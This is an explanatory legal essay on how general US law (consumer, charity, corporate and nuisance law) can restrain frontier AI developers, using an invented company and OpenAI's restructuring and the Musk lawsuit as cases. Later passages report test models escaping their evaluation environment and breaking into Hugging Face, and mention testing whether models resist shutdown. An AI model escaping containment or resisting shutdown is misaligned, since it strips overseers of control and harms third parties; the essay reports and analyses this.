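# Using General Law Against Dangerous AI Development: Charity, Corporate, Securities, Consumer, Product Liability and Nuisance Law

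## What general law can do to an AI developer

Companies that build advanced AI systems must obey many laws not written for AI. Like any other business, a developer can face claims under consumer law if it misleads customers and under securities law if it misleads investors. If it is a charity, a state official supervises how it uses its property. These older laws matter because there are few alternatives. *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, an outline by the app makers' trade group ACT | The App Association, starts from the fact that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Only a few states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The practical question for anyone who thinks such a company is being reckless is which existing laws could make it test more carefully,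 delay a model or change how it runs one.

General-purpose legal doctrine, or general law, means a rule that applies to all businesses, charities or persons and that no legislature wrote for AI. AI-specific law means a statute or regulation whose duties fall on AI developers or AI systems as such. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, gives California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, as a clear case of AI-specific law, because it puts new requirements specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is less clear, because it forbids copying a musician's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI voice cloning had become good. It is also unclear how to classify an old, neutral law that happens to burden AI far more than anything else. Bullock found no court decisions that help much with either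 problem.

State enforcers have mostly chosen to apply existing law to AI rather than wait for AI statutes. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes attorneys general (each state's chief legal officer) using the broad consumer statutes they already know. In February 2026, Connecticut's attorney general published a memorandum on how existing state law applies to AI, announced in *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

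What general law can do to an AI developer depends largely on the danger. A chatbot may injure its user, for instance with bad medical advice. Someone may misuse a model to break into a network or make a weapon. Developers may also lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts outside the limits they set and they cannot stop it at once. Any of these could grow into a catastrophe that kills or ruins more people than any company could compensate. Courts deal with injuries to identifiable people every day but have had very little experience with loss of control.

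### A broken promise

Suppose Pellworth, an invented frontier developer, posts a safety policy on its website promising not to release any model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon and whether it resists shutdown. In March a rival announces a launch. Pellworth cancels the outside test, releases its new model a week later to 100,000 paying subscribers in California, and leaves the policy up. The model has not hurt anyone so far.

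The same four questions determine what each legal doctrine can do about dangerous AI development: who may sue, what conduct the doctrine covers, what the claimant must prove, and what a court can order. These questions are easiest to apply to consumer law.

### Who may sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim. It usually belongs to someone the defendant has concretely harmed, and sharing the public's alarm is not enough. In federal court this limit is constitutional, because Article III confines judges to actual cases and controversies. States can allow more people to sue. California's constitution has no case-or-controversy clause, as the California Attorney General's *Brief of the Attorney General as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2022) explains, so the state's legislature may let people sue who would otherwise lack standing.

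From 1933 to 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, injured or not. A handful of lawyers began searching public records for minor violations by nail salons and auto repair shops and threatening to sue unless the owners paid a few thousand dollars. Voters responded in 2004 with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property. Public prosecutors can still sue without meeting that requirement. The statute's text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, authorizes suits by the attorney general, district attorneys and the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, among others.

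A subscriber who chose Pellworth over a cheaper rival because of its safety policy therefore has a decent argument, but a neighbor who worries about the model and never bought anything has no argument.

Advocacy groups fall somewhere in between. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), a doctors' association had spent more than 200 hours of staff time countering an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can qualify to sue by spending its own resources against a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had (At the Lectern, *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing*, 2023). Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. So a nonprofit that advises schools on AI tools might qualify if it had to rewrite its guidance once the Pellworth policy turned out to be false, but a nonprofit founded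 last month to sue Pellworth would not.

### What conduct the law covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and most state consumer statutes use similar words. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". The Pellworth policy fits this definition well because it is specific and false, and some customers plausibly care about it.

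But this part of consumer law forbids misleading customers about testing. It does not forbid selling an untested model, so a competitor that had made no promises about testing could skip the same test without deceiving anyone.

Unfairness is broader because it requires no false statement. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Someone could try to apply this standard to the untested Pellworth model, but that would be a harder case, partly because the victims of a biological weapon would not be hurt as consumers.

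Other doctrines apply to other parts of the same story. Charity law would matter if Pellworth held its assets for a public purpose, and securities law if it had repeated the promise to investors. Product liability concerns the model's design and the warnings that came with it, and public nuisance concerns interference with the safety of the public at large. Each claim would fall under an established legal category. *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), a note from the law firm Buchalter, tells business readers that the complaint will allege deception, discrimination or price fixing, and that the AI will be a background fact. Using established categories makes such claims easy to start, but a developer can do something very dangerous that fits none of them.

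### What the claimant must prove, and how they find out

Each doctrine requires different proof. For deception, an enforcer must show a misleading statement that was material, meaning likely to matter to a customer's choice, but need not show that anyone was harmed. A product liability plaintiff must show a physical injury or property damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, so a suit against Pellworth cannot begin unless someone has been hurt or property has been damaged. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most US courts test for a design defect by having the jury weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. Fewer courts have adopted a more demanding version, which requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design.

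The best evidence is usually inside the company, such as who cancelled a test and what the engineers said about it that week. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, can bring out this evidence. But a private plaintiff has to file suit first, and often has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting much.

Public enforcers can start earlier by issuing a civil investigative demand, a formal order to produce information before any suit is filed. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law school text, describes this as a powerful tool that most civil litigants lack. The FTC can use such a demand to get documents, oral testimony, physical things and written answers to questions. If the recipient objects, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to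 file special reports for a general study, even when it isn't investigating a particular violation, and publish parts of what it learns.

### What a court can order

Damages are money that a defendant pays to the people it harmed. In theory they also deter harm, because a producer that expects to pay for injuries will take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. Damages for a broken promise that has injured nobody may be very small. If Pellworth charges $20 a month and has to refund one month to all 100,000 subscribers, it pays $2 million.

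Civil penalties go to the government and can be calculated without adding up anyone's losses. California sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation for both unfair competition (Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 17206*) and false advertising (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*). The total depends heavily on what the judge counts as one violation. Pellworth's ceiling under either statute is $250 million if each subscriber counts as a violation, but $2,500 if the web page counts as one. Under federal law, the FTC ordinarily cannot get a civil penalty for a first deceptive act. The company must have broken an existing order or a specific trade rule, or have known that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case.

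An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary one before trial. This is the most important remedy for AI danger because an enforcer can ask for it before the harm happens. The FTC can go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. California's attorney general can act against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, in the words of the complaint in *People v. Hyundai*. An official who heard in March that Pellworth had cancelled its test could, in principle, have asked a judge for an injunction during the week before the release.

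The judge might have ordered Pellworth to run the test it had promised, or might instead have ordered it to correct the web page, which would have ended the deception but left the model on sale. An injunction has to fit the violation, and when the violation is a false statement, correcting the statement may be enough.

A settlement can include terms that a judge might never have imposed after a trial. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* notes that attorneys general can settle without first filing a complaint, or can enter a consent judgment, which resolves the case on terms both sides accept and has the force of a court order. At the federal level, a company can sign a consent order without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to judicial review. The public normally gets thirty days to comment, and after the order becomes final, each breach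 can bring a civil penalty. Pellworth could agree in such a deal to an outside test before every release for the next ten years, and its first breach of that promise could then bring a penalty.

### Before the harm and after it

Prescription drugs in the United States are subject to both *ex ante* rules, which apply before an injury, and *ex post* liability, which follows one. Regulators review a drug before anyone may sell it, and injured patients can sue afterwards. Sharkey wants the same combination for AI. In 2024, she described a transition period in which the *ex ante* rules did not yet exist and lawsuits had to play a larger role. Part of that role is producing information, because a company that fears a suit over a hidden hazard has a reason to keep looking for hazards after launch. What it finds can help regulators write better rules later.

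This is a good argument for harms that come one at a time, as drug side effects do, because people learn from the early injuries and the resulting lawsuits protect later users. It is much weaker for a danger whose first instance is a catastrophe. For that kind of danger, the useful parts of general law are those that don't require anyone to have been hurt: injunctions against imminent conduct, investigative demands, and duties that a company's directors or a charity's trustees already owe.

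### States, the federal government and the attorney general

Most of the general law that matters here is state law, including injury law, charity law, corporate law and fifty separate consumer statutes. Federal law supplies the main rules on selling securities, the FTC Act and the principal statute against computer intrusion. *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, an overview of the FTC's powers, points out that private citizens cannot enforce the FTC Act. The Act also defines a corporation as one that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members, which leaves a true charity largely outside it.

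Congress can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, so it matters what counts as general law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers but bar them from regulating AI development. As Lawfare has noted, the phrase "laws of general applicability" is seriously ambiguous. A California suit over the false Pellworth web page looks like the kind of case the White House would still allow. But if California won an order about how Pellworth must train its next model, Pellworth would surely argue that the state was regulating development.

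At state level, the attorney general is usually the most important official. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorized its attorney general to enforce its consumer statute. An attorney general can sue without having lost any money, demand documents before suing, and ask for penalties that a private plaintiff cannot. The National Association of Attorneys General also lists the power to sue as *parens patriae* (for the state on behalf of its citizens) and remedies that can include suspending a license. Attorneys general also represent the public's interest in charitable trusts (property that must by law serve a stated public purpose), where often nobody else has standing to sue. Open Casebook describes thirty years of growing cooperation among attorneys general, with offices investigating and suing together across state lines.

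An attorney general may seek restitution for Pellworth subscribers but does not represent them, and can settle on terms they dislike. Most attorneys general are also elected politicians, so politics can influence which cases they choose. The casebook pairs its material on investigative demands with a 2024 *Texas Tribune* article about the Texas attorney general stretching consumer law to pursue political targets.

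### Reach, speed and coalition

The doctrines differ so much that comparing them takes some common measures.

A claim's reach is how far back into a model's development it can go. A claim with the least reach lets a court change what a company says about a model. Claims with more reach can affect the decision to release the model, then the company's internal use of it before release, and finally its training. The Pellworth deception case starts with what the company says and will probably go no further unless a settlement extends it.

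Speed is measured from a dangerous decision to the first event that changes what the developer does. A doctrine that applies only after an injury is therefore slow even if the trial is quick. The change can also come before a verdict. An investigative demand sent in April may lead the developer to reschedule a cancelled test by May, while a jury verdict might take years to have the same effect.

Coalition means the people and institutions that a claim can attract as plaintiffs, enforcers, witnesses, funders or public supporters, weighed against those it drives away. Hardly anyone will defend false advertising, so the Pellworth case could attract attorneys general from both parties, angry subscribers, and perhaps a rival that paid for its own outside tests and resents the competition. The rival would be the first to leave if the same lawyers asked a court to stop Pellworth from training models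 at all.

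## Charity law and the OpenAI nonprofit

Charity law can reach further into a developer's decisions than a suit over false statements on its website, but only if the developer holds charitable property. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, holds such property because it started as a nonprofit in 2015 and a nonprofit still controls it. Two attorneys general have used this status to negotiate over who can halt its releases, and Elon Musk, its best-known early donor, used it to take the company to trial.

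### How charity law ties property to a purpose

A charity pays no tax on most of its income and can ask the public for money. In exchange, its property must keep serving the purpose in its founding documents. The charity can sell a building, pay good salaries or own a business, but its directors cannot give its assets to themselves or to investors. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. In a charity, they owe that loyalty to the purpose and to the people who should benefit from it.

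The job of enforcing this falls to the attorney general, because a charity has no shareholders who can sue managers for wasting its money, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous and vaguely defined to hire a lawyer. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, including OpenAI, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, under a statute cited in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. That statute covers a charity's compliance with its articles of incorporation as well as with any trust.

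Private parties have a more limited right to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the Musk case, traced the history of that right in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, allowed suits by trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. The court remained wary of suits from the general public, which could harass a charity. California's Corporations Code also lets a charity's current directors and officers sue, along with anyone to whom the attorney general grants relator status, meaning permission to bring the case on the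 state's behalf.

It is less clear whether donors can sue. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that would send the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet them. UCLA took the money and never hired a qualified person. It argued that only the attorney general could sue, but a California appeals court disagreed. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, now lists the person who created the trust (the settlor) among those who may sue.

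A donor has to prove that the gift created a trust, which requires an intention to create one, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. Someone who mails $100 to an animal shelter has made a gift but probably hasn't created a trust. An attorney general has an easier case because the state can enforce the charity's founding documents whether or not any donor attached conditions.

### From charity to company

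Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that they would try to open-source it, and that the organization would not exist for anyone's private gain. Its mission today is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

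By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for this. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, while the others seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees could earn only a capped return. The cap was generous, since the nonprofit would share only in returns above $250 billion. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the subsidiary, which the nonprofit still controlled. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

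In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control too. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9 after reading news of the plan. The version OpenAI announced in December would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring.

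In May 2025, seven months after Jennings began her review, OpenAI gave up the plan to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. That is the department's own account, and others were also pressing OpenAI. Musk had sued in August 2024, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On May 15, after dropping the plan, OpenAI replied to the petition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

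OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation got a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Neither attorney general went to court. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated October 27, and Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, both with conditions attached.

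### The California and Delaware terms

The two sets of conditions overlap heavily. The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds those shares. Its own board decides whether to give them up.

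The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". On ordinary business, directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh profit.

A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board must oversee safety practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit also had to have at least one other director who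 did not serve on the company's board.

The OpenAI nonprofit must consent to any change to the company's mission, sale of control, move of either headquarters out of California, or weakening of the rights of the Class N shares. Under the California memorandum, it must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting. The attorney general's office can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. It cannot veto the change, but it can use the notice period to object or ask a judge to step in. For material changes to the safety committee's authority, the memorandum requires only "advance notice" and sets no number of days. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

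Members of a nonprofit board committee must also be available to meet the California office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available to meet it every quarter. The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.

If OpenAI breaks the California terms, the attorney general can take the dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so the attorney general would most naturally ask for an order requiring OpenAI to comply. The office agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material, and it expressly waived none of its rights. If OpenAI misled the office, Bonta or a successor could therefore challenge the restructuring itself. Unwinding it would hurt investors who had nothing to do with the deception,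 so a judge would probably look for a milder remedy.

Delaware's terms are conditions of its decision not to object. To enforce them, Jennings would have to sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying, "We are not shy to go into the courtroom." Neither set of terms lets a member of the public sue.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued on August 5, 2024, without waiting for the attorneys general. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had obtained millions of dollars in donations from him by promising a charity and had then built a for-profit business. By November the complaint had grown to 26 claims and added two plaintiffs, Musk's own AI company xAI and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis, as well as new defendants including Microsoft. Musk wanted California's attorney general, Bonta, to join as a plaintiff. When Bonta did not respond, Musk listed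 him as a defendant, according to a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

In that order, issued on March 4, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction to stop the conversion before trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise likely suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an injunction would benefit the public. The antitrust parts of the request failed badly because xAI's main evidence for an investor boycott was three newspaper articles.

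The charity claim was much closer. The judge called Musk's emails from the period when he was upset about OpenAI's direction "highly suggestive", but there were also signs that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, which was not enough to block the conversion (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She agreed that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", as Local News Matters reported, and offered an expedited trial on that claim in the fall of 2025.

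The judge accepted that the harm would be irreparable but still would not stop it. The donor's claim to a trust was the weak point, and an attorney general would have had an easier argument there.

The trial was postponed to the spring of 2026. Before it, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are not in dispute. It argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. Musk had given about $38 million, much of it through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, where donors recommend gifts but no longer own the money. OpenAI said that using these funds had cut his link to the donations and that he had never specified a purpose for them. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in January 2026 and left the facts for trial. She also let one claim against Microsoft go forward, finding "considerable evidence" that the company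 had actual knowledge of wrongdoing, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

### The verdict of May 2026

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into a liability phase and, if needed, a remedies phase, and had given the jury only an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The Decoder (2026) put the amount at stake at $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that the company had restructured because it had to compete with Google DeepMind.

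Three claims remained on the verdict form. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation of breaching a charitable trust. He accused the same three and OpenAI Group of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained at his expense and should give the gains back. And he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* shows that the order of the questions mattered a great deal. The first was whether the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, barred the trust claim. The jurors, who took less than two hours in all, checked "yes" and gave the same answer on unjust enrichment. Following the form's instructions, they then skipped everything else, including whether anyone had breached a trust, what Microsoft had done, and OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted badly himself.

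Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so given when he filed, it was late if the clock had started before August 2021. OpenAI could point to several earlier events. Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In Musk's favor, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had noted in January that there was no evidence Altman told him the details of the profit cap or the transfer of nearly all the assets, and Microsoft's $10 billion came only in 2023. The judge had earlier refused to throw the case out as late, the Daily Journal reported, because Musk's version of events put his claims inside the deadline, but the jury evidently did not believe that version.

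Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, May 18, and dismissed both claims as untimely, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). In a post, Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The American Bazaar, 2026). The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be hard to win (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when someone knew enough to sue is mostly a question of fact. Eight days after the verdict, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase on the antitrust claims.

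So nobody has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI broke one. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in both 2025 and 2026 that Musk had standing, because a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. Those rulings help future donors somewhat, but California courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of California law. Some lesser claims failed for reasons other than timing. She dismissed two racketeering claims for good in August 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), and in January 2026 she ruled for Microsoft on unjust enrichment and interference with contract.

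The deadline that defeated Musk would not necessarily defeat the state, because section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust. Most donors who learn slowly that a charity is drifting will have the same trouble as Musk, because when the drift is gradual, a defendant can argue that the time limit started running on any of many early dates.

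### What came out in discovery and testimony

Musk lost, but his lawsuit made more of OpenAI's internal records public than the attorneys general's negotiations did. The most quoted documents are Brockman's private notes from 2017. In September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". These notes are good evidence of what one founder thought about Musk but weaker evidence about the trust, because Brockman could have been dishonest with Musk even if Musk's gifts carried no legal conditions.

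According to Microsoft's files, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saw OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture in March 2018 and wondered whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Another document, from February 2022, listed removing the nonprofit from formal control as an objective of a restructuring. That was more than two years before Jennings read about such a plan in the news.

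Kolter gave the most useful testimony on safety. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain (2026) collected both passages from the trial transcript.

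### Objections to the 2025 terms

Critics attacked the deal immediately. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony seven months later partly answers this criticism. The committee had twice asked for a delay and got it, which suggests that it has some real power. But he gave few details about when or why the committee had acted, so it is hard to tell whether it overrode anything the company badly wanted to do.

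The structural objection that almost the same people sit on both boards has held up better. When the nonprofit's directors supervise the company's directors, they are mostly supervising themselves. To address this, the agreements require annual training on fiduciary duties and two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff for overseeing the company. The news organization CalMatters asked OpenAI what would keep the foundation independent, but the company did not respond.

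The attorneys general defend the outcome mainly by comparing it with what OpenAI first proposed. Jennings called it the product of "a long and intensive negotiation" and stressed that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Their case is strong when the outcome is compared with the December 2024 plan, because the nonprofit would have lost all control under that plan and instead kept the power to appoint the board and stop releases. Critics compare the deal with the older structure, in which the nonprofit's control was not confined to particular subjects and a cap limited investors' returns, and by that standard the public lost a lot.

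OpenAI denies that there was any betrayal. Its trial lawyer, William Savitt, said after the verdict that OpenAI is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI is right, because the jurors never decided whether there was a betrayal.

An attorney general can also choose to negotiate when critics would prefer a lawsuit, and nobody else can easily force a lawsuit. Negotiating had advantages in this case. A judge who found that OpenAI had misused charitable assets might have ordered it to pay the nonprofit more money, but probably would not have created a rule about what directors may consider when they discuss safety. However, the negotiations were private and produced no ruling on whether the 2019 transfer or the 2025 restructuring was lawful, so the next attorney general to face a charity of this kind can use the agreement as a model but will have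 no precedent to cite.

### The agreement after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was the first serious test of the 2025 terms. In a report that September, Not For Private Gain assessed each term. It rated the power to halt releases as "compliant", based on Kolter's testimony, and the mission-only rule for safety decisions as "potentially noncompliant".

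The lower rating rests on a series of decisions inside OpenAI. Its responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. These look like bad decisions, but they may not have broken the rule, which limits what *directors* may consider. A director can make a terrible safety decision while considering only the mission. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need evidence that the board was involved and that money influenced it. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

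The attack also exposed a weakness in the usual description of the committee's power as the power to halt releases. Halting a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes during training or testing. The committee's authority over "model development" may cover such cases, but OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval rights.

OpenAI had other deadlines approaching when Not For Private Gain wrote. It had until late October 2026 to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. By early September it had not done so, and the two directors it added in July had joined both boards. Its first annual report on the mission was also due soon. Until then, there was no public sign that either attorney general had formally invoked the 2025 terms. California sued in November 2026 after the attack, but that case falls under public nuisance and computer-access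 law.

### Developers without a charity

Most frontier developers have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. If the invented developer Pellworth had started as an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, charity law would not apply to its cancelled test. A public benefit corporation has a public purpose in its charter, but its property belongs to the company and its shareholders, as it does in an ordinary company. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023.

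Even at OpenAI, the purpose that charity law protects is partly to build AI. The founders wrote "research, development and distribution" into the founding documents, so a court could hardly rule that developing AI betrays the charity. It could ask whether the directors are developing AI for humanity's benefit or for investors, but that would not settle whether anyone should be developing it now. The closest thing to a limit on development is a promise in the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that the company must use in carrying out its mission. If another safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI is supposed to stop competing with it and start helping. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still stands by this promise and to explain how it would work.

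## Directors' duties and public benefit corporations

Corporate law applies to developers that charity law doesn't cover, because every corporation's directors owe it fiduciary duties, whether or not it ever held charitable property. Delaware's law matters most because Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and in the company's interest rather than their own. Judges rarely hold directors liable just because a decision turned out badly. Under the business judgment rule, they presume a decision was legitimate if the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith. If the board of Pellworth, the invented developer, reads a long risk memo, debates it for three hours and releases the model anyway,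 its directors are nearly immune from liability. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

### The duty to watch for danger

That excuse does not cover a board that fails to monitor the company at all. The law firm Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors can be liable for failed oversight even where the charter protects them from claims of carelessness, because Delaware law treats this failure as disloyalty.

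The Caremark rule is named after a health care company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, approved a modest settlement. The court also wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* explains that a plaintiff can win by showing either that the directors never put in any reporting system or controls, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

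Both versions require bad faith, so a weak system or a missed warning is not enough. Directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs", a standard quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019). Judges have called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

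Holding directors liable for failed oversight became somewhat less difficult in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it. Blue Bell's managers had dealt with food inspectors and reported to the board on general operations. But the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, although safe food was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream. The Supreme Court was willing to infer bad faith from these failures.

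Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports, and failed to act after the first crash in 2018. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case in September 2021, and the directors settled two months later for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Carrier Management (2021) reported that insurers would pay the money to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers. Boeing also agreed, three years after the first crash, to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, publish annual safety reports, and provide an ombudsperson for at least five years to hear certain engineers' concerns.

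### A board that hears about escapes

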